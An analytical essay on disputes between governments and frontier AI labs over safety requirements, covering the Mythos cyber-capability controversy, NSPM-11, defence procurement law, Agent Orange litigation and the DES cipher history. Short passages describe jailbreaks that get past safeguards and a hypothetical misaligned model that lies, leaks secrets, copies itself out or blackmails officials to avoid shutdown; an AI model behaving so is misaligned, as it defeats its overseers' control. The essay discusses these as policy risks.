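# Whose safety requirements prevail when governments and frontier AI labs disagree about the threat

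## Threat models, safety requirements and the means of imposing them

Governments and AI companies both set safety requirements for powerful AI models. These are conditions on how people build, guard, release and use the models, imposed to counter some danger. A requirement might be that a model refuse certain requests, or that only vetted staff handle it. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Most of the leading developers are in the United States, where the two sides have clashed openly over safety requirements in 2026. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) fell out with Anthropic over what the military may do with the company's models. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. Older disputes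 over weapons specifications and encryption were similar. In all these disputes, both sides usually took danger seriously but had different dangers in mind.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model, a term from software engineering, states what someone wants to protect, from whom, and how harm could occur. The W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a working draft from the consortium that writes web standards, describes a threat actor, who has goals and motives; a threat, which is an event or action that could do damage; and an asset, which is anything of value that could be damaged. Damage to a person is called a harm. Engineers who follow the guide draw a picture of the system, list what could go wrong, and write a response to each item. The response can be to accept the threat, as long as they record it.

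The security consultancy Shostack + Associates writes in *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* that people clarify their requirements when they decide what to do about each threat. The firm's shorter introduction, *Threat Modeling*, recommends writing down every sentence that begins "I assume" and checking it afterwards.

Two careful parties can follow all of this, start from the same facts, and still reach opposite requirements. They may value different assets or suspect different people. One may define the system as the model alone, and the other as the whole army that uses it. They may also make different assumptions about what others will do. For example, Anthropic wrote in its own policy, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, that it might lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, because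 its share of the added risk would be small. The Pentagon also reasoned from competition in its January 2026 AI strategy, and concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

There is also a dispute about who is entitled to write the threat model. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) distinguishes safety from security, which people tend to conflate. It defines safety relative to the risk a society will tolerate, across the whole system including its users, and security relative to a policy that some owner has written. By these definitions, the labs' "safety" frameworks are mostly security, because the labs write their own thresholds. A government can add that the law has a better claim to represent society than a company's terms of service. That seems right, but Rosen argues in *Expert Comment*, an essay from the University of Oxford, that existing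 law leaves large gaps on AI-enabled domestic surveillance and on autonomous weapons, so "whatever the law allows" settles less than it appears to.

### One ability, four requirements

AI models now find far more software flaws than they did in 2024. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, Google's Project Zero, a team of security researchers, announced in 2024 the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model, and the counts stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, found more than 500. Its successor Mythos found thousands of serious flaws, by Anthropic's count, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Mythos can also write exploits, the code an attacker needs to break in through a flaw.

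The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications and helps defend military networks, so a model that refuses to write exploits is defective for its purposes. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to every model on the market, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). Citing the New York Times, Defense One added that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to gauge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The Financial Times also reported offensive use, although The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* reports that the role of Anthropic's engineers in live operations is unclear.

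The agency also has a reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, introduces the 2017 charter of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, under which US officials decide whether to tell a vendor about a newly found flaw or withhold it. They weigh four sets of interests, which CIO Dive lists as defensive, commercial, international, and those of intelligence, law enforcement and operations. A secret flaw keeps its value only until someone else reports it, so a lab that reports thousands of flaws to vendors helps the public but hinders intelligence agencies.

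An official trying to keep the ability away from rivals would naturally require that foreigners be shut out. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to do so for Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5, which the company sold to the general public, and its sibling Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for everyone. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 as a result, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. The conflict was therefore partly between two arms of one government with different threat models, as well as between the state and the company.

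Anthropic was worried about what ordinary customers might do with its models. In April it limited Mythos to about 40 organisations because of the model's offensive power, Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026). When it later sold a model of this class widely, it relied on safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic conceded that no developer can yet stop every jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards. It aimed instead to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, to watch for them, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could study the jailbreaks.

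A company defending its own network needs a model that will readily attack its code, which is nearly the opposite of such caution. Cloudflare ran Mythos on 50 of its own code repositories and judged it a real advance on earlier models, and Palo Alto Networks used frontier AI to find seven times its usual monthly number of flaws, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber. Mozilla found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, though the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* notes that only three deserved an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

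These requirements conflicted over a single prompt. According to Anthropic, the alleged jailbreak behind the June order essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws. Defenders do this every day, but to an official concerned about foreign hackers, it was a way around the safeguards. Neither description is wrong, because the wording of a request does not show who wrote it or what they will do with the answer.

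Evidence could narrow the empirical part of the disagreement. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, public models. If that holds generally, restricting one model does little, whoever imposes the restriction. If Cloudflare's impression is the better guide, a restriction gives defenders some time. But even with full agreement on that question, the NSA would still want the exploits, while banks would want the patches.

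### What each side fears

Governments' fears tend to include theft by a foreign power and hostile use of AI. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), commits the government to protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in a statement among the NSA's *News & Highlights* that AI is rapidly changing cyber risk.

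The remaining fear is dependence on a supplier. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for relying on single vendors. It tells agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Treating suppliers and adversaries alike is reasonable enough from a commander's point of view, since a system that stops working in the middle of an operation is unusable whatever the motive.

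Labs worry about misuse by anyone who buys access. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) sets out how a range of developers describe the people they are guarding against, under two headings, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. Surveillance by a paying government falls under neither. Developers have set limits on it through usage policies, the contract terms that list what customers may not do. Anthropic drew two red lines of this kind for the Pentagon, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, treating the state as another customer that might do harm.

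The labs' other two fears concern the model itself. It may be unreliable, which matters a great deal if it is choosing targets. It may also pursue aims that nobody gave it and resist correction, so that its developers lose control of it.

Governments and labs agree on the need to stop thieves from copying model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they need each other's help to do it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that stopping a determined state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. NSPM-11 offers labs shared intelligence, staff vetting, and protection against distillation attacks, in which an outsider trains a copy on a model's answers.

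Governments have at least as much reason as labs to worry about losing control of AI. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) describes what a misaligned model, whose aims conflict with its user's, might do inside a classified network: lie, leak secrets, copy itself out, or blackmail officials who try to shut it down. It proposes that developers use structured evidence to show the government that misalignment and resulting harm are both unlikely. NSPM-11 likewise requires military AI to be "steerable" and "controllable", and defines the latter as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

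Governments and labs can agree on a word and still disagree about who should have control. Anthropic counts its ability to detect an attack and shut it down among its safeguards. Under NSPM-11, a supplier's ability to shut down a military system is itself the threat. I do not think any drafting can remove this conflict, because both sides are describing the same ability.

### Where a requirement can sit

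A developer can impose a requirement by training the model to decline certain work. The model keeps this behavior wherever its weights are deployed, including on classified networks, so a customer who objects needs a differently trained version.

Safeguard classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they judge dangerous, are easier to adjust. A developer can loosen them for one trusted customer and keep them tight for the public. Jailbreaks still get through, however, and Anthropic admits that many users find the classifiers too broad. They also protect a model only when its host runs them, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights, can run it without them.

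The contract can impose the requirement instead, through a usage policy or its opposite, the "any lawful use" clause that the Pentagon now demands, which permits everything the law allows. Contract terms bind people but don't change the software, so a supplier that cannot see what happens on a classified network has little means of checking compliance. OpenAI seems to have relied on both contract terms and engineering. Rosen writes that it accepted the Pentagon's clause but reportedly negotiated cloud-only deployment and a place for its own security-cleared engineers. The Pentagon and OpenAI have not published the contract.

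Security rules govern who may access the model weights, how a company vets its staff and how long it keeps data. Law takes precedence over all of these, but the term covers instruments that vary widely in strength. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is internal policy, which the department can rewrite without Congress. Trump's order of 2 June states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing of new models. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), the export order on Anthropic ten days later effectively created a licensing regime.

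### The means of imposing a view

Each side has ways of making its own threat model the one that counts:

- Buying elsewhere: a customer drops a supplier whose conditions it dislikes and signs with a rival.
- Contract terms: either party makes its view a condition of the deal.
- Exclusion: a government bars a supplier from its systems, as the Pentagon did to Anthropic in March 2026 under a supply chain statute.
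- Compulsion: a government orders a company to serve it, for which the main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950.
- Export control: a government forbids a company to supply foreigners without a licence.
- Secrecy: officials classify a test, a threshold or a reason, and the other side must argue with something it cannot read.
- Refusal to sell: a company withholds a product, or keeps it to customers it trusts.
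- Litigation: either party asks a court to say that the other has exceeded its powers.

How a government imposes a demand matters as much as the demand itself. Rosen points out that the Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic or invited new bids. It instead excluded the company under a statute it had previously used against vendors linked to foreign adversaries, which gave every other supplier reason to consider whether it could be treated the same way. Exclusion can also have exceptions. NSPM-11 requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly defy its policies, but an agency head may waive this for up to a year to meet pressing needs.

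### What counts as prevailing

Which side prevailed depends on who had the formal authority to decide, what the product or policy looked like afterwards, and who bore the resulting expense, delay, loss of access or added risk.

The answers often conflict. The Pentagon used its authority to call Anthropic a supply chain risk, yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos in April. Anyone judging by the formal decision alone would miss that. The answers also depend on when one checks. Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone on the evening of 12 June, but by 1 July Anthropic was announcing its return, as MLex reported in *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

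Risk is the hardest of the three to trace, because it often falls on people outside the dispute. When Anthropic limited Mythos to about 40 organisations, it had the authority to do so and shaped the product as it wanted, but the risk fell on everyone whose software those organisations did not check. Schneier on Security gives the example of a flaw that the company misses in the software of a hospital or a power grid, where the people harmed "never had a say".

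## Defence contractors and government specifications, 1950 to 2025

The Pentagon set the safety requirements for the products it bought long before it bought any AI models. Its officials write a specification, or approve one written by a contractor, and inspectors check the product against it before the department accepts delivery. A contractor that considers the design dangerous can warn the officials, raise its price or decline the work.

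In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), a lawsuit over a helicopter crash, Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Supreme Court majority that choosing a design for military equipment requires balancing technical, military and social considerations, including "the trade-off between greater safety and greater combat effectiveness". Scalia thought officials should strike that balance without juries second-guessing them. On this view, a less safe product can be the right one to buy if someone with the authority to choose it did so.

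The party that writes a specification is also partly responsible for its defects. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1918, a builder named Spearin had agreed to construct a dry dock to government plans that required moving a storm sewer. Spearin moved the sewer, it broke and flooded the site, and the government refused to pay. The Court held that a contractor who must follow the government's plans is not responsible for defects in them. That dispute was only about the builder's own money, and the harder cases came when a product built to specification injured someone.

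### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Companies cannot always decline the work, because the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company take a government order. The Pentagon threatened to use the act against Anthropic in 2026. Congress passed it to speed up mobilisation for the Korean War. According to Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, a history written for the US Army, the act gave President Truman the power to put some contracts ahead of others, allocate materials, requisition equipment, expand factories, and control wages and prices.

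Four of the seven titles of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lapsed in 1953, according to Nicastro's (2024) testimony to Congress. The power to requisition property ended on 30 June. Title I survives, and the Congressional Research Service explains that it allows the president to require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence and to give them priority. Officials attach a priority rating to the order and can set a delivery date. A company that refuses risks civil and criminal penalties.

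These powers determine which customer is served first and when the goods arrive. They do not directly cover what the goods must be like, but the government can write a specification into a contract that it compels a company to accept. The nearest known case of officials using the Act to set a product's safety terms is probably Agent Orange, where compulsory contracts fixed both the formula and the label. Even there, the government was buying a product made to its own recipe, not ordering a company to remove the safeguards from something already on sale.

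The best-known limit on presidential compulsion comes from a case in which Truman did not rely on the Act. In April 1952, a few hours before a nationwide steelworkers' strike was due to begin, he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills, with the companies' own presidents running them for the government. The Act still contained its requisition title, but government lawyers called that route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis and argued that the president had inherent power to act.

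The Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in *Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), less than eight weeks after it happened. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize them had to come from Congress or the Constitution. No statute authorised the order, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let the government seize plants in labour disputes. Black also held that the president could not use his authority as commander in chief to take private property to keep production going, which was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities".

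Black also wrote that Congress could authorise such a seizure. *Youngstown* is therefore little help to a company facing an order clearly within the Defense Production Act, but more useful to one that can show officials have used the Act for something Congress never approved.

### Agent Orange

From 1964 to 1968 the American military bought a herbicide code-named Agent Orange to spray in high concentrations over Southeast Asia, to strip away the enemy's hiding places and destroy its food. Several chemical companies supplied it through fixed-price contracts under the Defense Production Act. The Supreme Court's *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996) concerned two of them, Hercules and the Wm. T. Thompson Company. The military prescribed the formula and gave detailed manufacturing instructions, which both companies followed. They also complied with its order to mark each drum with a three-inch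 orange band and nothing else that would identify the contents.

Thompson told the courts that the government had threatened it with civil and criminal fines and had, to some extent, seized its processing facilities, a harsher form of compulsion than the phrase "priority order" suggests. At least one of the companies objected explicitly before it signed.

Agent Orange contained dioxin, a toxic by-product, and what each side knew about the danger at the time is still disputed. The companies alleged that the government knew the product was unsafe and did not tell them. They also alleged that the labelling rule stopped them from printing advice that might have protected people, such as dilution instructions, while the military let soldiers use the empty containers for showers and barbecues. Justice Stephen Breyer set out these allegations in dissent, at a stage of the case when he had to assume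 they were true, and no jury ever tested them.

Court rulings offer some indirect evidence about what the makers knew. In the late 1970s veterans and their families began suing nine manufacturers, and nearly 300 plaintiffs later chose to pursue their claims separately from the main group. The appeals court ruled against these plaintiffs solely on the basis of the government contractor defence, which protects a company that built what the government specified. That defence normally fails if the company kept from the government a danger that only the company knew about. The judges therefore seem to have thought that the makers had not hidden anything important from officials, but this is not a finding that the makers knew nothing.

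In the main group's Agent Orange case, one judge accepted the contractor defence in May 1983, but a second judge took over, withdrew that ruling and ordered a trial. In May 1984, hours before the trial was due to start, the companies settled by agreeing to pay $180 million into a fund, each contributing according to its market share. Hercules paid $18,772,568 and Thompson $3,096,597, and together they had also spent more than $9 million on lawyers and other defence costs. The companies did not concede that Agent Orange had made anyone ill, and a judge later found that the plaintiffs who sued separately had no credible evidence that it had caused their injuries.

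Hercules and Thompson then asked the government to reimburse them. Both relied on Spearin, arguing that the government had vouched for the result by writing the specification. Thompson also argued that a government which compels a company to produce something dangerous implicitly promises to cover the losses. The Justice Department answered that the government had never promised that its orders would not lead to lawsuits.

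The Supreme Court sided with the government by six votes to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that when the government issues a specification, it promises that the contractor can do the job by following it, but does not promise to cover claims from third parties. A contracting officer was also very unlikely to have made an implied promise of unlimited cover, because federal law bars officials from committing money that Congress has not appropriated. Congress had also passed detailed statutes allowing officials to cover contractors' losses in particular fields, such as nuclear accidents, and these would have been pointless if such a promise arose automatically.

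Thompson also relied on a clause in the Defense Production Act under which nobody "shall be held liable for damages or penalties" for complying with an order. Rehnquist read this as "immunity, not indemnity", meaning that a company can use the clause as a defence when sued, but the government does not have to repay a company that settles. The Court did not decide how far the defence reaches. The government's lawyers argued that it covers only complaints from customers whose orders the company had to delay.

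Breyer's strongest objection was that if the government alone knew the product was dangerous, and forced the sale, the supplier never had the chance to charge enough to insure itself. Rehnquist may well be right about what a 1960s contracting officer would have promised, but that does not answer Breyer's complaint that the companies could not have known to ask for a promise. Rehnquist replied to the plea for fairness that the veterans could not recover from the government either, because a 1950 ruling bars service members' claims for injuries in military service. The government chose the formula and the label and compelled the sale, but paid nothing towards the settlement.

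### The supplier's duty to disclose

The makers might have won if they had not settled, because the Supreme Court endorsed the contractor defence four years later, in *Boyle*. David Boyle was a US Marine helicopter copilot whose CH-53D crashed off the Virginia coast during a training exercise in April 1983. He survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the manufacturer, arguing that it had designed the escape hatch badly. The hatch opened outwards, so water pressure held it shut underwater, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000.

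By five votes to four, the justices held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if it meets three conditions:

1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew about and the United States did not.

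For the hatch, the first condition requires that an official actually considered a design with an outward-opening hatch, and the second that Sikorsky built the hatch as the drawings showed it. Under the third, if Sikorsky's engineers had realised that a crew could not open the hatch under water, and the Navy had not, Sikorsky would have had to tell the Navy or lose its protection. The justices did not decide whether Sikorsky had met the conditions. They sent the case back because it was unclear whether the appeals court had left that factual question to a jury, as it should have.

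Scalia included the third condition because a supplier that reports a danger may lose the contract. If withholding that information carried no liability, suppliers would have a reason to keep quiet, and officials would choose designs without knowing the dangers. But the condition only covers dangers that the supplier already knows about. The Court rejected a stricter rule that would, in some cases, have made contractors point out safer alternative designs, because it feared that contractors would then avoid helping with design.

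Justice William Brennan pointed out in dissent that a manufacturer that carelessly overlooks an obvious flaw keeps its immunity as long as an official approved the plans. He suspected that this approval might be no more than a rubber stamp from someone who lacked the expertise to spot the problem. The rule punishes concealment, which matters a great deal when the supplier understands the product better than the buyer does, but it gives suppliers little reason to look for defects.

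The defence also does not protect a manufacturer when the government made no decision about the disputed feature. Scalia gave the example of an officer who orders stock helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards. According to a case summary from Louisiana State University, it is uncertain whether the defence extends beyond military suppliers.

### Clearances and cyber security

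The government also sets conditions on how contractors guard what it shares with them. To receive classified material, a company needs a facility clearance, an official finding that it can be trusted with secrets. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company. Its senior managers need personal clearances, and it must appoint a security officer, disclose foreign ownership and limit the foreign owners' influence if officials are worried about it. The government decides which threats these rules address, chiefly foreign spies and disloyal employees, and a company that refuses to accept its judgement does not get the work.

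Many more companies hold sensitive but unclassified information. The Pentagon depends on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. Since 2016 the department has required those that handle controlled unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements set out in NIST SP 800-171. For years, however, it largely took contractors' word that they were complying.

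The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined how well contractors protected sensitive government information. Contractors had reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, according to *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a summary by NDIA, a defence industry association. The auditors selected 26 contractors, but only nine had contracts that they could evaluate. They found that contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Inside Defense also reports that the military services and defence agencies had no process for checking whether companies had the required controls. Nine contractors is a small sample, but the lack of a checking process does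 not depend on the sample, and it meant that the department could not know whether the other contractors complied.

The Pentagon responded in 2020 with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which added few security requirements and was mainly meant to have someone check the existing ones. At Level 1, for the least sensitive contract information, a company assesses itself every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 covers the 110 requirements, and for defence-related information an accredited outside firm must do the assessment every three years. At Level 3, for the most critical unclassified information, government assessors check the 110 requirements and 24 more.

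Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defence industry, and many objected to the expense. The Pentagon simplified the scheme in 2021 and estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The rules became final in October 2024, and self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. According to SecurityWeek, outside assessments for Level 2 are planned to start on 10 November 2026, and a third phase a year later.

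The second phase did not happen on schedule. The scheme had authorised only 92 assessment firms by December 2025, and GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not worked out what to do if there were too few assessors. On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, citing prohibitive costs and a shortage of assessors that were driving small contractors away (Stanciuc, *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*, 2026). Officials said the aim was to keep companies in the defence industry and reduce red tape, not to weaken security (SC Media, *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements*, 2026).

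The department then asked the industry for its views and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is unsurprising, since the respondents were largely those who would have had to pay. But Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer at the Pentagon, argued in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that by late October the Pentagon's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

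For now, the Department of War enforces the 110 requirements through self-assessments and a limited number of assessments by its own staff. Companies must still affirm every year that they comply. This is better than the arrangement that the auditors criticised in 2019, because the government does some checking, but most contractors are again assessing their own compliance. The department had full authority to require outside checks, but it gave way because keeping its suppliers mattered more to it than having them certified.

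### Where the comparison with AI holds

The disclosure rule in *Boyle* transfers well to AI. An AI developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails, and an official choosing between a cautious model and a compliant one needs that knowledge. In the Agent Orange litigation, by contrast, the government allegedly knew more about the hazard than the manufacturers did. With AI, each side may know something the other doesn't, because the military knows how it intends to use a model and may classify the details, in which case neither side can write a complete threat model alone.

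The comparison between defence contractors and AI labs is weaker on specifications. An engineer can check a hatch against a drawing, but nobody can write a comparable specification for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from learned numbers that no one chose individually. Officials can ask for test scores or forbid certain refusals, but they will still be accepting a model with much behaviour that no specification covers.

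Frontier models are also general products, sold mainly to civilians. An agency that buys the commercial version is much like the officer who orders helicopters by model number, so the developer probably could not rely on the *Boyle* defence if the model caused harm. An "any lawful use" clause would not change that, because it covers the customer's use of the model and not its design. An order for a version without a particular safeguard would come closer to supporting the defence, and the developer would have a fair claim to it if it had told officials what the safeguard was meant to prevent.

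Civilian sales also affect bargaining power. Thompson made a military product to a military formula under threat of fines. A lab with millions of other customers can more easily do without a government contract, but it also has more to lose if an order changes the product its other customers use. The lab may also keep running and updating the model after the sale, whereas a helicopter manufacturer hands the aircraft over. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 treats that continuing control as a threat to military operations.

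The security rules fit AI least well because they cover controlled unclassified information, which is information that the government creates or possesses, or that a company creates or possesses on its behalf. Model weights that a lab trains for its own business generally fall outside that definition, so a lab could meet all 110 requirements for protecting the Pentagon's data and still leave its most valuable files poorly guarded. Security rules written for AI suppliers came later.

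## Cipher standards and voluntary review of research, 1973 to 1994

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of secret bits, can read it. In the 1970s American banks and civilian agencies began to want good ciphers to keep out thieves and foreign spies. The NSA wanted them protected too, but a cipher good enough for an American bank could also protect a foreign ministry whose messages the agency hoped to read. Because these ciphers were mainly for civilians, the government couldn't settle the matter by writing a specification and inspecting the delivery, as it could for a helicopter or a herbicide.

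### A cipher for banks and agencies

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), which later became NIST, published a call for a standard civilian cipher. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a short history of the project, the bureau wanted a design that could be completely public, so that security would depend only on keeping the key secret. It asked the NSA to help evaluate the entries, and none was good enough. After a second call in August 1974, IBM submitted a cipher that had grown out of its work for Lloyds, a British bank that wanted to protect its cash dispensers.

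NSA officials disagreed about whether to help, according to Johnson's *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1998), an internal NSA history that the agency partly declassified in 2007. One camp held that securing American communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Once the agency had decided to take part, officials debated how to limit the damage. One attraction of a single influential standard was that it might drive out competing ciphers and leave the NSA with fewer to attack.

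The NSA gave Walter Tuchman, who led IBM's work, a security clearance and had him work with its staff. The resulting cipher, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), became official in 1977. DES scrambles data in 64-bit blocks over 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight substitution tables, called S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four. Without the S-boxes, an attacker could describe the whole cipher with linear equations and solve them.

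IBM changed the S-boxes, the cipher's substitution tables, during the NSA's review. The cryptography wiki on Fandom quotes Alan Konheim, one of the IBM designers, who recalled that IBM sent the tables to Washington and "they came back and were all different". Critics suspected a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. After a staff investigation, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the agency of tampering, finding that IBM had made all the pertinent decisions and that the NSA had only "indirectly assisted" with the tables. This finding is hard to reconcile with Konheim's memory. Tuchman said he had changed the tables to meet a security requirement he had not previously known about. He couldn't say what it was, because the NSA had asked IBM not to discuss it.

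### The attack that outsiders did not know

Coppersmith (1994), another of the IBM designers, gave the explanation in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*. By 1974 the IBM team knew of a then unpublished method, now called differential cryptanalysis, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it.

An attacker using this method encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows the difference through the cipher. DES combines message and key by exclusive-or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 0 when two bits match and 1 when they don't. If *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages and *k* is a piece of the key, then

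(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference going into an S-box without knowing the key. The attacker can exploit an S-box if some output differences occur more often than others. Each S-box takes six bits, so it has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given input difference. There are 16 possible output differences, so an even spread would give each two pairs. In one DES S-box, a particular input difference produces the same output difference for eight of the 32 pairs, so an attacker who predicts that difference is right a quarter of the time.

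IBM's rules allowed at most eight pairs. If the attacker's predicted path runs through *n* S-boxes, the chance that every prediction holds is at most about (1/4)^*n*. Other rules forced any such path through an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. The chance of success for one pair is therefore at most about one in 4^19, or one in 275 billion. When the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the attack in the early 1990s, they estimated that breaking DES would take about 2^47 chosen messages. The attacker would have to get the victim's own machine to encrypt over a million gigabytes of text.

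Coppersmith helped design the tables and wrote partly to dispel the suspicion about them, so he isn't a neutral witness. But the tables are public, so anyone can check them against his rules, and NIST's history also concludes that the changes made DES stronger. He also explains the long silence. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and if the design rules had been published, they would have revealed it and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. DES users were therefore protected against an attack they had never heard of, and critics went on suspecting a trap door because they could not see the reason for the changes.

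### Fifty-six bits

The critics had a better case on the length of the key. The Senate committee wrote that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". IBM's original submission had a 112-bit key, according to Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, and the standard had a 56-bit key. Johnson describes 56 bits as a compromise, though the censors blacked out the words just before that description. Calling it a compromise would be odd unless the NSA had wanted an even shorter key.

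Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. A 56-bit key has 2^56 possible values, about 72 million billion. That was too many for an ordinary computer to try, but people disagreed about what a machine built for the purpose could do. The NBS (1977) report on one of its workshops records a participant's claim that $20 million would be enough to build one. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University gave the same price and thought only an organisation like the NSA could afford it.

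| Who estimated or built it | Cost | Time to search for a key |
|---|---|---|
| NBS officials, with the bureau's existing machines | none stated | 17,000 years |
| Most participants at the 1976 NBS workshop | $10 to $12 million | 6 months to 10 years, after 2 to 10 years of building |
| Diffie and Hellman, 1976 to 1977 | $20 million | 1 day |
| One scientist at the 1976 workshop, for a machine in 1990 | $72 million | 1 day |
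| Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, 1998 (actually built) | about $130,000 | 4.5 days on average |

This doesn't prove that the NSA was reading DES traffic in 1977. The agency recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring funds, which suggests that it did not expect anyone else to break the cipher soon. But a cipher with excellent tables and a short key is strong against everyone except an attacker with a very large budget, and the NSA was the most obvious such attacker. The agency guarded against a danger that outsiders didn't know about, but it also preferred a key that it might be able to break.

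NBS answered its critics by promising to review the standard every five years. The critics correctly replied that DES would be very hard to change once everybody used it. In 1987 the NSA itself proposed a better algorithm, but the banks had invested heavily in DES and asked it to leave the standard alone. Running DES three times with different keys was a workaround that gave an effective key length of 112 or 168 bits. NBS and Tuchman knew this in the 1970s, but NBS did not stress it in public.

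### The warning letter and the secrecy orders

While the government was adopting DES, the NSA was also losing its near-monopoly on cryptographic research. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each person has a public key that anyone can use to send them a message and a private key that only they can use to read it. Strangers could then communicate safely without first exchanging a secret. The following year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a practical way to implement the idea.

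*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a background paper for the National Academies, gives several reasons why the government wanted to restrict cryptographic research. Foreign governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, or discover that their existing ones were weak. Publication might also expose American codes, which stayed in use for a very long time. Some of the encoding equipment in service in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was designing machines to last until 2030. Wallerstein also warns that foreign agents might sabotage an economy that increasingly ran on electronic data, and that too much secrecy would delay strong civilian ciphers, which were one defence against this.

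In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that presenting some of the papers without government approval might break the arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but a journalist soon discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate committee concluded that no NSA official had prompted the letter. Johnson agrees that Meyer acted alone, but adds that Meyer had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, which was considering it along with others. The symposium went ahead, although some professors presented their students' papers so that the universities' lawyers would back the presenters. The government took no action.

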